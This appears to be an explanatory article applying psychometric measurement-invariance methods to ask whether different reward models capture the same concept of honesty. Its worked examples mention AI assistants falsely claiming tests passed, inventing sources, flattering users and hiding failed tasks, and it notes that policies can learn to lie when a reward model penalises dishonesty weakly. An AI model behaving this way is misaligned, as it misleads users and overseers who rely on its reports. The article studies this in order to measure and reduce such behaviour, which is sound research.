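# Do reward models share the same concepts? Measurement invariance tests and representation similarity

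## Reward models and the question of shared concepts

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people prefer. Developers train a language model by scoring its responses with the reward model and making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The people who supply the preferences are often instructed to favour honest, helpful and harmless answers. People may therefore describe two reward models as rewarding honesty even though the models treat different things as honest.

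Psychologists have a similar worry about questionnaires, because two groups of people with equal scores may not have equal levels of the trait. They use tests of measurement invariance to check whether a score means the same thing in different groups. Researchers can do the same check on reward models and, unlike with a questionnaire, can also inspect the numbers inside the network that produces the score.

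### From preferences to a score

Reward model training starts with comparisons in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, point out that such data mix several aims, including helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which developers put into guidelines and crowdworkers then interpret. Honesty therefore usually has no label of its own, and the reward model learns about it through many choices that also depend on tone, length and accuracy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

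The most common way to turn these choices into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives 0.73, and a gap of three points gives 0.95. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert derives the training loss from this probability. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the network minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response has a much higher reward, and it is large when the rejected response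 has the higher reward.

The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. A reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

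The network itself is mostly borrowed. Developers take an existing language model, the base model, and replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with one that outputs a single number. At every layer and for every token, a language model computes a long vector of activations, the hidden state. The reward comes from the last layer's hidden state $h$ at the final token:

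$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

The weight vector $w$ is the reward direction. Moving $h$ along $w$ raises the reward, and moving it at right angles to $w$ leaves the reward unchanged. The constant $b$ cancels in any comparison of two responses. Every analysis in *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models (Nadaf, 2026), builds on the fact that whatever such a model rewards must appear as movement along one direction in a space of typically 4,096 dimensions.

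In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a language model, the policy, to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model}).$$

KL measures how far apart the two distributions over responses are, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. A simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Learned reward models are now used alongside other signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes automatic checks of answers in mathematics and coding, and rubrics that a language model grades criterion by criterion. Honesty in open conversation can seldom be checked against an answer key, so some kind of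 learned judgement is hard to avoid there.

### Concept directions and probes

Suppose a reward model has hidden states with two entries instead of thousands, with $w = (0.5, 1)$ and $b = 0$. It scores an honest and a dishonest response to each of two prompts. In the first, a user asks a coding assistant whether it ran the tests, and it did not. In the second, a user asks for a source, and the assistant has none.

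| Response | Hidden state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits skipping the tests | (3, 1) | 2.5 |
| Claims the tests passed | (1, 2) | 2.5 |
| Admits having no source | (4, 3) | 5.0 |
| Invents a source | (2, 2) | 3.0 |

Subtracting the dishonest hidden state from the honest one gives (2, −1) for the tests and (2, 1) for the source. Their average, (2, 0), is a concept direction for honesty, meaning the direction along which texts with and without the concept differ. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts from a hidden state whether a concept is present. Here the rule "honest if the first entry exceeds 2.5" classifies all four responses correctly.

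The reward does worse than the probe because it separates the two answers about the source by two points but gives the two answers about the tests the same score. The average gap is one point, which equals $w \cdot (2,0)$. If the reward direction changes to (0, 1) and the hidden states stay the same, the probe still works perfectly, but the average reward for honesty falls to zero. The model now scores the honest answer about the source one point above the lie, and the honest answer about the tests one point below the lie. A probe can therefore read a concept perfectly from a reward model's hidden states even when the concept has no consistent effect on the score.

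Real extractions use the same arithmetic with more pairs. For a concept of deception, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses 80 pairs of sentences matched as closely as possible in length, structure and phrasing. It takes the mean difference of last-token hidden states over 60 pairs and keeps the other 20 for validation. Matching matters because if the honest sentences were longer, the direction would partly encode length.

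### Three questions in one

"Do these two reward models share the concept of honesty?" runs together three questions that need different evidence:

1. Do both models distinguish honest from dishonest text at all?
2. Do they make the distinction in the same cases?
3. Do they reward it equally?

A probe gives evidence about whether a model internally distinguishes honest text from dishonest text, and scores on matched pairs show whether that distinction affects the reward. The toy example shows why neither test can replace the other.

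Whether the cases coincide is harder to establish, because "dishonest" covers a mixed group of behaviours. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model rather than a reward model, using statements true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fiction, or in ethics. A probe trained on one type worked well on the others. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. So a probe may fail to transfer from one kind of lie to another even if the model has a common direction, because the training examples did not pick it out.

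Ying and colleagues also found that the arrangement changes during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the 70B model, probes trained on the other truth types reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying before post-training and 0.62 after it. Developers initialise reward models from checkpoints at various stages of post-training, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that abilities from post-training appear to carry over into the reward model. Two reward models could therefore represent honesty differently before either is trained on preference pairs, though neither paper tested this directly.

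Reward models can use different scales, so equal raw scores need not mean equal reward. Nadaf compared two open reward models with 8 billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. On a small diagnostic set, they ranked 93.5% and 94.2% of pairs correctly, but their typical gaps between better and worse responses were 4 to 10 points for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Rescaling would remove that difference, but it would not change the angle between a concept's direction and the reward direction. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, which included agreement, verbosity and hedging but not honesty, and measured the cosine of each with the reward direction (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular). The largest cosine was 0.340 in Skywork and 0.080 in ArmoRM. Part of that difference may come from ArmoRM's design, which combines 19 objectives with weights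 that depend on the prompt, so its "reward direction" is only an average. Skywork also penalised confident wording while ArmoRM rewarded it, but that result rests on two pairs of texts.

### What equal accuracy can hide

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better response higher. In a hypothetical example, reward models A and B both score 80% on an honesty benchmark of 100 response pairs, 25 for each of four kinds of dishonesty.

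| Kind of dishonest response | A correct | B correct | A closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a source | 23 | 23 | With lengths matched, A stays at 23 and B drops to 13 |
| Agrees with the user's mistake | 23 | 13 | B is near chance |
| Hides a failed task | 13 | 23 | A is near chance |
| Claims to be human | 21 | 21 | Same pairs correct; average gap 2.0 for A, 0.2 for B |

On invented sources, B does not distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones. The honest answers happened to be longer, and B rewards length. On flattery and hidden failures, both models penalize some dishonesty, but in different cases. On claims to be human, the models rank every pair the same way, but the gaps between their scores differ in size. If these gaps are measured in standard deviations of each model's scores on ordinary responses, a lie that makes a response more pleasant must raise its score by 2.0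 standard deviations in other ways to beat the honest response under A, but by only 0.2 under B. A policy trained against B would learn to tell such lies much more easily.

Released models show a milder version of the pattern. In most of RewardBench 2's six domains, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, and the overall score is the average across domains. Malik and colleagues report an average of 76.5 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and 76.1 for their own Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2. INF-ORM scores lower than their model on factuality, the domain nearest to honesty (74.1 against 81.3), but higher on safety (96.4 against 88.4). The factuality score covers only whether a response contains errors, so it does not separate an honest mistake from a lie.

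### Who needs the answer

Anyone who swaps one reward model for another assumes that the two are interchangeable. Christian and colleagues dispute that assumption after comparing ten open models. Two of these came from the same developer, but one gave its top score for the greatest thing ever to "Love" and the other to "Freedom". Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models and found that performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. They advise copying a good reward model's recipe rather than its checkpoint. *R-Align* (2026) reports on two generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a verdict. Their benchmark accuracy was comparable, but the policy trained with one kept improving while the policy trained with the other collapsed.

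A bad swap can have causes other than differences in concepts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can improve very slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that model gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy is likely to produce. A bad swap is therefore weak evidence about honesty unless someone has also checked the spread of the rewards.

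People who average several reward models hope that the errors will cancel. If they averaged raw scores from Skywork and ArmoRM, Skywork's scores would determine nearly every comparison because the gaps between them are much larger. Putting the scores on one scale fixes that, but the models may still measure different things. If one model penalises flattery and the other ignores it, the average penalises flattery at half strength. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data. Two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, but they also shared errors, which averaging cannot cancel.

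Comparisons of "honesty" scores carry the most direct risk of misleading readers, because the name suggests that the scores measure the same quantity. A higher average raw reward on honest texts may reflect only the arbitrary zero of the reward scale, and a higher accuracy may reflect a different mix of cases. Similar overall rankings don't establish that two models share a concept either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) splits each language model's choices into several internally consistent orderings. It finds pairs of models whose overall rankings are similar while some of the underlying orderings disagree, and pairs where the reverse holds.

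Psychometricians use factor models and tests of increasingly strict levels of measurement invariance to decide when scores are comparable, but nobody appears to have published the full series of tests across reward models. The existing evidence comes from scores on shared texts, reward models trained to differ in one known respect, and methods that compare hidden states or connect one network to another.

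## Measurement invariance in psychometrics

A test or questionnaire has measurement invariance if people at the same level of a trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, worked out much of the theory behind the tests now in use. The definition is

$$F(X \mid \eta, g) = F(X \mid \eta),$$

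where $X$ is an observed score, $\eta$ is the latent variable, $g$ is the group and $F$ is a probability distribution. A latent variable is a quantity, such as mathematical ability or honesty, that nobody observes directly. Researchers infer it from several observed scores, which they call indicators or items.

The definition allows groups to differ in the trait itself. If pupils in one country know more algebra than pupils in another, they should get higher scores. Invariance fails if two pupils who know the same amount of algebra have different expected scores because of their country.

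A latent variable is also narrower than the concept it is named after. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, point out that a person can receive an estimated score on a latent variable, which the analyst builds from particular items, but never on the concept itself. A set of honesty items could pass every invariance test across two groups and still leave out half of what people mean by honesty.

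### The factor model and its four levels

Most researchers test invariance with a factor model, which treats each answer as a straight-line function of the latent variable plus error:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on item $j$. The intercept $\tau_j$ is the expected score when the latent variable is zero, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how much the expected score rises when the latent variable increases by one unit. The error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else that affects the score. Since a latent variable has no natural zero or unit, researchers usually set its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in one of the groups.

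In multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which items reflect which latent variable, fits the model to all groups at once, and then forces more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups.

| Level | Equal across groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which latent variable | Only the structure, no quantities |
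| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | Spread of the latent variable and its relations to other variables |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Group means |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Chances of passing a cut-off at the same latent level |

The means and variances of the latent variable are left unconstrained at every level of invariance, because differences in them reflect differences between the groups rather than a flaw in the test.

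Configural invariance would fail if, in one group, people who admit mistakes also tend to refuse to flatter, while in another group the two habits are unrelated. The second group then has no single honesty variable to compare with the first group's.

Metric invariance gives the latent variable the same unit in each group. Wu and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented mathematics item whose loading is 1 for American pupils and 0.5 for Japanese pupils, with both intercepts at zero. An item score of 2 then corresponds to a latent score of 2 for an American pupil and 4 for a Japanese pupil. With equal loadings, a researcher can ask whether an extra hour of homework is associated with the same gain in both countries, but still can't say which country is ahead, because the scales may have different zero points.

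Scalar invariance fixes the zero. Suppose that groups A and B answer a four-item questionnaire and both have a latent mean of 0.

| Item | Loading in both groups | Intercept in A | Intercept in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |

Perhaps the translation of item 4 is milder in B's language, so everyone in B agrees with it more readily. The average total is 16 in A and 17 in B, although the groups don't differ in the trait. Because the loadings add up to 4, a reader who trusts the totals will conclude that B's latent mean is 0.25 higher than A's. If B's latent mean were −0.25, both groups would average 16, and the totals would hide a real difference.

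Everyone in B gets the extra point on item 4, so it doesn't change the correlations between items. An analysis that uses only correlations or covariances, as most did for a long time, will therefore miss it. Wu and colleagues cite a review of applied psychology from 2000 in which 99% of the studies tested loadings but only 12% tested intercepts, so most of the studies could not support a comparison of group means.

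Strict invariance matters for selection because error variance affects who passes. If the pass mark is 18 and the error in the total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an applicant with an expected total of 16 passes about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2 in another group, an applicant there with the same ability passes 16% of the time. For a strong applicant with an expected total of 20, the larger error lowers the chance of passing from 98% to 84%. For reasons like this, Meredith argued that fair admissions and employment tests require strict invariance. Many researchers test only up to scalar invariance, since latent means remain comparable when the error variances differ.

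### Two people with the same score

Under scalar invariance, two people with the same latent level have the same expected score. But a psychologist comparing two test results knows only the scores and must infer the latent levels from them. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, showed that equal scores need not imply equal expected latent levels, even if every loading and intercept is the same across groups.

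The reason is that a score contains error, so the best estimate of a person's level also draws on the average of their group. Write $S$ for the total score, $\kappa$ for the group's latent mean, and $\omega$ for the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the latent variable. Then

$$E(\eta \mid S) = (1-\omega)\,\kappa + \omega\,\frac{S - \sum_j \tau_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The fraction is the latent level implied by the score alone. With $\omega = 0.8$, the estimate gives this level a weight of 0.8 and the group mean a weight of 0.2. If both groups have this $\omega$ and their latent means are 0 and 0.5, two people with the same score, one from each group, differ by 0.1 in expected latent level. Comparing individuals across groups by their total scores is therefore unbiased only if the groups also have equal latent means and equal values of $\omega$, neither of which strict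 invariance ensures.

The bias is often small. Sočan reanalysed a ten-item resilience questionnaire, with totals from 0 to 40, that fitted the scalar model well. Respondents with more education had a latent mean 0.342 standard deviations higher than the rest, and their reliability $\omega$ was 0.788, compared with 0.840 for the rest. Among people with the same total, the more educated had higher expected resilience if the total was below about 33 and lower expected resilience if it was above. The difference exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only for totals of 12 or less. It would disappear if $\omega$ were 1, so adding good items to a test, which raises $\omega$, makes individual scores easier to compare.

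### How much misfit to accept

A model with equal loadings is nested in the same model with free loadings, meaning that it is a special case of it. Adding an equality constraint cannot improve the fit. The researcher has to decide whether the fit gets worse by more than chance would produce, and whether the difference is big enough to matter.

The traditional test uses the chi-square statistic, $\chi^2 = (N-1)\,F_{\min}$, where $N$ is the sample size and $F_{\min}$ is the smallest possible discrepancy between the means and covariances implied by the model and those in the data. If the equalities hold, the rise in $\chi^2$ from one model to the next follows a known distribution. With five added equalities, a rise of more than 11.07 is significant at the 5% level. Whether a given discrepancy is significant therefore depends on the sample size. If the equalities raise $F_{\min}$ by 0.01, $\chi^2$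 rises by 5 in a sample of 501 people and by 50 in a sample of 5,001, so invariance is rejected only in the larger sample.

Researchers therefore also look at indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the model beside a baseline in which the items are unrelated:

$$\mathrm{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_{\text{model}} - df_{\text{model}}}{\chi^2_{\text{baseline}} - df_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

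The degrees of freedom, $df$, are the number of means and covariances in the data minus the number of parameters the model estimates. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and lower values are better.

The most common cut-off comes from simulations that Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold published in 2002. They compared 20 fit indices and recommended accepting the stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. Fang Fang Chen later proposed pairing that limit with a maximum rise of 0.015 in RMSEA, the rule followed in *Determinants of higher education teachers’ intention to use technology-based exams*. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data they knew to be non-invariant and found that a much tighter limit, a CFI change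 of 0.002, worked well. Most of the simulations behind such rules had only two groups, and nobody has shown that the same cut-offs suit every model.

The choice of criterion can decide the result. *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students’ perception, motivation, and performance* compared male and female students. Making the intercepts equal raised $\chi^2$ by 70.15 for 15 added equalities, which clearly fails the chi-square test. The CFI fell from 0.976 to 0.966 and RMSEA rose by 0.008, which passes under Chen's rule, and the researchers accepted scalar invariance. They would have rejected it under the limit of 0.002 on the fall in CFI.

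Wu and colleagues showed the same disagreement on a larger scale. They used 1999 results from an international mathematics test for 13- and 14-year-olds in Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Canada, Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Five topic scores, such as algebra and geometry, served as indicators of one latent variable. All 21 pairs of countries passed the configural test on RMSEA. The table shows how many pairs passed the next two steps under three rules.

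| Step | Chi-square difference | CFI falls by at most 0.01 | CFI stays at 0.90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | 2 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Equal intercepts | 0 of 21 | 7 of 19 | 19 of 21 |

The rule in the last column is poor, because a model can lose a lot of fit and still stay above 0.90. Under the middle rule, which Wu and colleagues adopted, all seven pairs that passed the intercept step were between countries they had classed as culturally similar. The ten tested pairs that combined an English-speaking country with an East Asian one all failed, and their CFI fell by 0.03 to 0.10, which is too much to pass under any reasonable cut-off. The exact threshold matters mainly for pairs near it, and the size of the drop is worth reporting as well as whether the pair passed.

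### Differential item functioning and anchors

A failed scalar test shows that at least one intercept differs, and researchers then want to know which. In educational testing this problem has its own name, differential item functioning (DIF), and its own family of models. Many test items are simply right or wrong, and a straight line is a bad model of a probability. Item response theory uses a curve instead:

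$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = a_j\,\eta + d_j.$$

The discrimination $a_j$ corresponds to the loading, and $d_j$ to the intercept. An item has DIF if either differs between groups. For example, a person at $\eta = 0$ answers an item with $a = 1$ and $d = 0$ correctly half the time. If $d$ is 0.6 higher in a second group, a person there with the same ability answers correctly 65% of the time. When only $d$ differs, the gap in log odds is the same at every level of ability, and psychometricians call the DIF uniform. When $a$ differs, the gap depends on ability and may change sign.

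In *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field, Wallin and Huang (2026) distinguish DIF from differences in success rates and from unfairness, both of which people confuse with it. Different success rates are not enough to show DIF, since one group may know more. An item with DIF is also not always unfair. For example, a word problem that is harder for second-language readers is a flaw in an arithmetic test, but it may be appropriate in a test of whether pupils can follow written instructions.

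The oldest methods for finding DIF use people's total scores as a stand-in for ability instead of fitting a latent variable. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure compares the groups' odds of success on one item among people with similar totals. Logistic regression makes a similar comparison and can also test whether the gap between groups changes with the total. If several items in the total favour one group, both methods match people who differ in ability.

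Models with a latent variable have the same difficulty in another form. Suppose a researcher raises every latent score in group $g$ by a constant $c$ and lowers each item's DIF to compensate:

$$\eta^* = \eta + c, \qquad \delta_j^* = \delta_j - a_j c,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between the groups' intercepts on item $j$. The predicted answers stay exactly the same. The data therefore cannot show how much of a gap belongs to the people and how much to the items.

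The researcher chooses one or more anchor items and assumes they work identically in both groups. An example from Wallin and Huang shows that this choice has large consequences. It has five items, all with a discrimination of 1. The first three have no DIF, and the other two favour the second group.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Second group's latent mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
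| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | $\mu$ |
| Estimate with item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | $\mu + 0.8$ |

Using item 5, the most biased item, as the anchor makes it look unbiased. The three unbiased items then look biased against the second group, and that group looks more able than it is. Both rows fit the data equally well, so a larger sample would not show which is correct.

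Choosing anchors is therefore circular, because the researcher must know which items are free of DIF to pick good anchors, but needs anchors to test for DIF. A common workaround is purification, which starts with most items as anchors, drops those that show DIF, and repeats until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable set can still contain biased items, because each round measures DIF on the scale defined by the previous round's anchors.

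Another approach is to assume that DIF is rare and choose the constant $c$ that minimizes the total amount of DIF. For items with equal discriminations, that constant is the median of the DIF values. In the example the median is 0, so the rule recovers the true values. If the true values were 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the median would be 0.8, and the rule would report no DIF in the three biased items and DIF of −0.8 in the two sound ones.

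We can draw some conclusions without an anchor. The difference between items 4 and 5 is −0.2 in both rows of the table, so we can conclude that the two items changed relative to each other, but not which one is biased. No such analysis can detect a bias that affects all items equally, because it looks exactly like a real difference between the groups. Detecting it requires outside information, such as groups whose latent levels the researcher already knows or has set deliberately. Obtaining such groups is more realistic with texts for reward models than with people.

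### Partial and approximate invariance

Barbara Byrne, Richard Shavelson and Bengt Muthén proposed in 1989 that researchers can still compare groups when some items fail the invariance test. Under partial invariance, the model keeps parameters equal across groups for the items that pass and lets the others differ. In the four-item questionnaire above, freeing the intercept of item 4 brings both latent means back to 0. This estimate depends on items 1 to 3 and applies only to the latent means, so the raw totals of 16 and 17 are still not comparable.

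In *Measurement Invariance*, Cheung (2025) lists three common ways to find the items to free: modification indices, alignment (described below), and direct comparisons of the parameters between groups. A modification index estimates how far $\chi^2$ would fall if the researcher dropped a particular equality. With all three methods, the researcher uses the same data to choose the anchors and to estimate the difference between groups. Wallin and Huang note that ordinary confidence intervals do not account for the uncertainty from that choice and so tend to be wrong.

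Approximate invariance does not require any item's parameters to be exactly equal across groups. In the Bayesian version, the researcher assumes before seeing the data that the differences between groups are small and centred on zero. If the assumed variance of an intercept difference is 0.01, 95% of the differences should lie within about 0.2 of zero. The data can move an estimate outside that range, but with few respondents the result may depend heavily on the variance the researcher chose. Alignment, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, suits comparisons of many groups. It searches for group means and variances that leave a simple pattern of item differences, and it too relies on an assumption about what non-invariance usually looks like.

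Items can also be tested for DIF when the groups are unknown. In *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), Wallin and Huang estimate from the answers alone which people respond similarly and which items work differently between the resulting groups. They show that when discriminations can differ too, the assumption that few items have DIF must determine the latent variable's unit as well as its zero. They advise caution when interpreting the results if DIF is widespread.

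A simulation in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) shows how much partial invariance can help if the anchors are correct. In American surveys, Black respondents score higher than White respondents on a standard measure of authoritarianism, which asks what qualities matter most in children, yet they hold more egalitarian views on policy. Zheng asked whether the questions work differently in the two groups.

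Each simulated survey had 1,000 respondents, split evenly between two groups whose true latent means differed by 0.2. The respondents answered eight items with ordered categories. A model for such items replaces the intercept with thresholds, the points on an underlying scale at which a person moves from one answer to the next. Four items had equal thresholds in both groups. On the other four, Zheng raised the thresholds for the simulated Black respondents by between 0 and 0.5, so they needed a higher latent level to give the same answer. With a loading of 1, a shift of 0.5 outweighs the true difference of 0.2, so the group with the higher latent mean gets lower scores on those items.

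Zheng ran 500 replications of each condition and estimated the group difference in three ways:

- The average of the four shifted items drifted further from 0.2 as the shift grew.
- A full scalar model, which forced all eight items to be equal, did adequately when the answers contained little noise and the items had enough categories, and got worse as noise increased.
- A partial scalar model, which held only the four sound items equal, came closest to 0.2 in nearly all conditions.

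The partial model had an advantage because Zheng specified which four items were sound, which researchers rarely know. The raw average used only the four bad items. The simulation therefore shows how much correct anchors help, but it doesn't test whether researchers can find them.

In the four national surveys Zheng analyzed, from 2008 and 2016, the chi-square test rejected equal thresholds but not equal loadings. To estimate the latent difference, Zheng used anchors from outside the authoritarianism scale, such as whether people enjoy complex thinking or how warmly they feel towards various ethnic groups. In three of the four surveys, these anchors also failed the test of equal thresholds. Zheng argues that anchors need only equal loadings. But equal loadings fix the unit of the latent variable and leave its zero free, so any estimate of the difference in means still depends on an assumption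 about thresholds. Zheng concludes that Black respondents remain higher in latent authoritarianism, although the 2008 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project data did not support this. That conclusion depends on the same assumption about thresholds.

### The dispute over strictness

Scalar invariance is especially hard to establish in surveys of many countries. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) draw the usual conclusion that without it, researchers cannot confidently rank the countries by their latent means. The political scientist Christian Welzel, who studies how values differ between societies, thinks researchers who follow this rule discard good measures. He and several colleagues argued this in a 2021 article, where they called non-invariance an overstated problem, and the article led to an exchange with leading psychometricians.

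A later reply, *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023), describes non-invariance as an arithmetic artefact that arises when group means lie far apart on scales with fixed ends. For example, if half of one country answers yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers is 0.25. If 95% of another country answers yes, the variance is 0.0475. With so little variation, the item's correlations with other items tend to shrink and its loading falls, even if people in both countries understand the question in the same way. On this view, invariance tests penalise the questions that separate countries most clearly.

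Welzel also holds that a measure should be judged by what it predicts. In a response that Rudnev (2016) posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that scholars reject scales for weak internal coherence even when those scales are strongly linked to the outcomes that theory predicts. On this view, if countries' scores on a values index correlate with their political institutions, the index must be measuring something.

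Another argument is that a values index need not reflect a single hidden cause. For example, an index of social position may add up income and education without any assumption that one trait produces both. Psychometricians call such an index formative, and they call a measure reflective if the latent variable is supposed to cause the answers. The items of a formative index need not correlate, so a factor model is the wrong test for it.

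Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject the formative reading of values and call several of the key arguments conceptually and statistically incorrect. They answer the appeal to prediction by arguing that correlating country scores with anything else already assumes the scores are comparable. They give two examples where ignoring a violation of invariance substantially changed the conclusions.

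In some countries, people may tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. This habit raises their scores on the values index and on any other attitude measured in the same way, so the two correlate across countries because of the habit. In a simulation in the supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values*, a critique of Welzel's index, this kind of country-level bias adds to the correlations between attitudes.

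Meuleman and colleagues have the stronger argument about prediction when both measures come from the same survey. An outcome from another source, such as election records, would be much better evidence because respondents' habit of agreeing would not affect it. Welzel and colleagues are right that the fixed ends of a response scale can distort loadings, but this is a reason to use a model with thresholds, which accounts for those ends, and gives little support to skipping the invariance test. The objection is weaker for reward models because their raw output has no fixed ends.

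How strict the invariance requirement should be also depends on the comparison. In a correlation across 80 countries, small intercept differences in various directions mostly add noise. With only two groups, a single intercept can produce the entire difference between them, as item 4 did in the questionnaire above.

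## Designing an invariance test for reward models

To run an invariance test on reward models, a researcher must first decide what to treat as the people, the items and the groups. The two designs here are proposals, not published studies, although several of their parts have precedents.

### Persons, items and groups

A model can be either an instrument or a subject of measurement. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that fairness research treats models as instruments and people as subjects, whereas benchmarks treat models as subjects. The design of an invariance test for reward models depends on which role they have.

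Design A uses reward models as instruments. The persons are responders, which are sources of answers whose honesty the researcher deliberately varies. For example, one responder might be a chat model whose system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) tells it to admit every mistake, and another might be the same model told to hide half of its mistakes. The items are prompts from several settings, and every responder answers all of them. The groups are the reward models, each of which scores every answer.

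In Design B, the subjects are reward models. Each item is a pair of responses, one more honest than the other, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the more honest one higher. The reward models are grouped by the family of their base model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Responders | Reward models |
| Items | Prompts from several settings | Preference pairs |
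| Groups | Reward models | Base-model families |
| Latent variable | How honest a responder is | How reliably a reward model favours honesty |
| Number of persons | Hundreds or thousands | Often 20 or fewer |
| Main dependence | The same responders appear in every group | Many models share a base model or training data |

Responders are easy to create, since each needs only a new system prompt. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) provides a precedent, treating personas as the persons in an item response model and comparing across families of language models. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats each sampled answer as a person and each criterion in a grading rubric as an item, with its own difficulty and discrimination. Adding a second judge would make that set-up a version of design A.

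A standard multi-group analysis assumes different people in each group, but in design A both reward models score the same answers. An unusually eloquent answer will probably get extra reward from both, so their errors correlate. Suppose each error has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.8. The difference between the two errors then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, but an analysis that assumes independence would use 2. Its standard errors would be 2.2 times too large, and it would miss real differences. The remedy is to put both models' scores into one factor model and let the errors for the same item correlate, as researchers do when they test the same people twice.

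Sharing responders also removes an ambiguity found in human studies, where it can be unclear whether a difference in scores comes from the people or the items. In design A, both reward models score identical answers, so any difference in the scores comes from the reward models.

The researcher can also give each reward model its own latent variable and estimate the correlation between the two variables, because two models can have the same loadings on different traits. If one model responds to accuracy and the other to hedging, both could have loadings of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in four settings, and they would pass a standard test of equal loadings. A correlation of 0.3 between the latent variables would show that the models are responding to different traits.

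Design B has too few persons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading reward models from the Llama and Gemma families, and *Rejected Dialects* (2025) covers 17 that vary in size, training data and base model. If a family contributes five models, a correlation of 0.5 between two items has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.96. With five models and five items, the usual method of fitting a factor model fails because the covariance matrix has no inverse.

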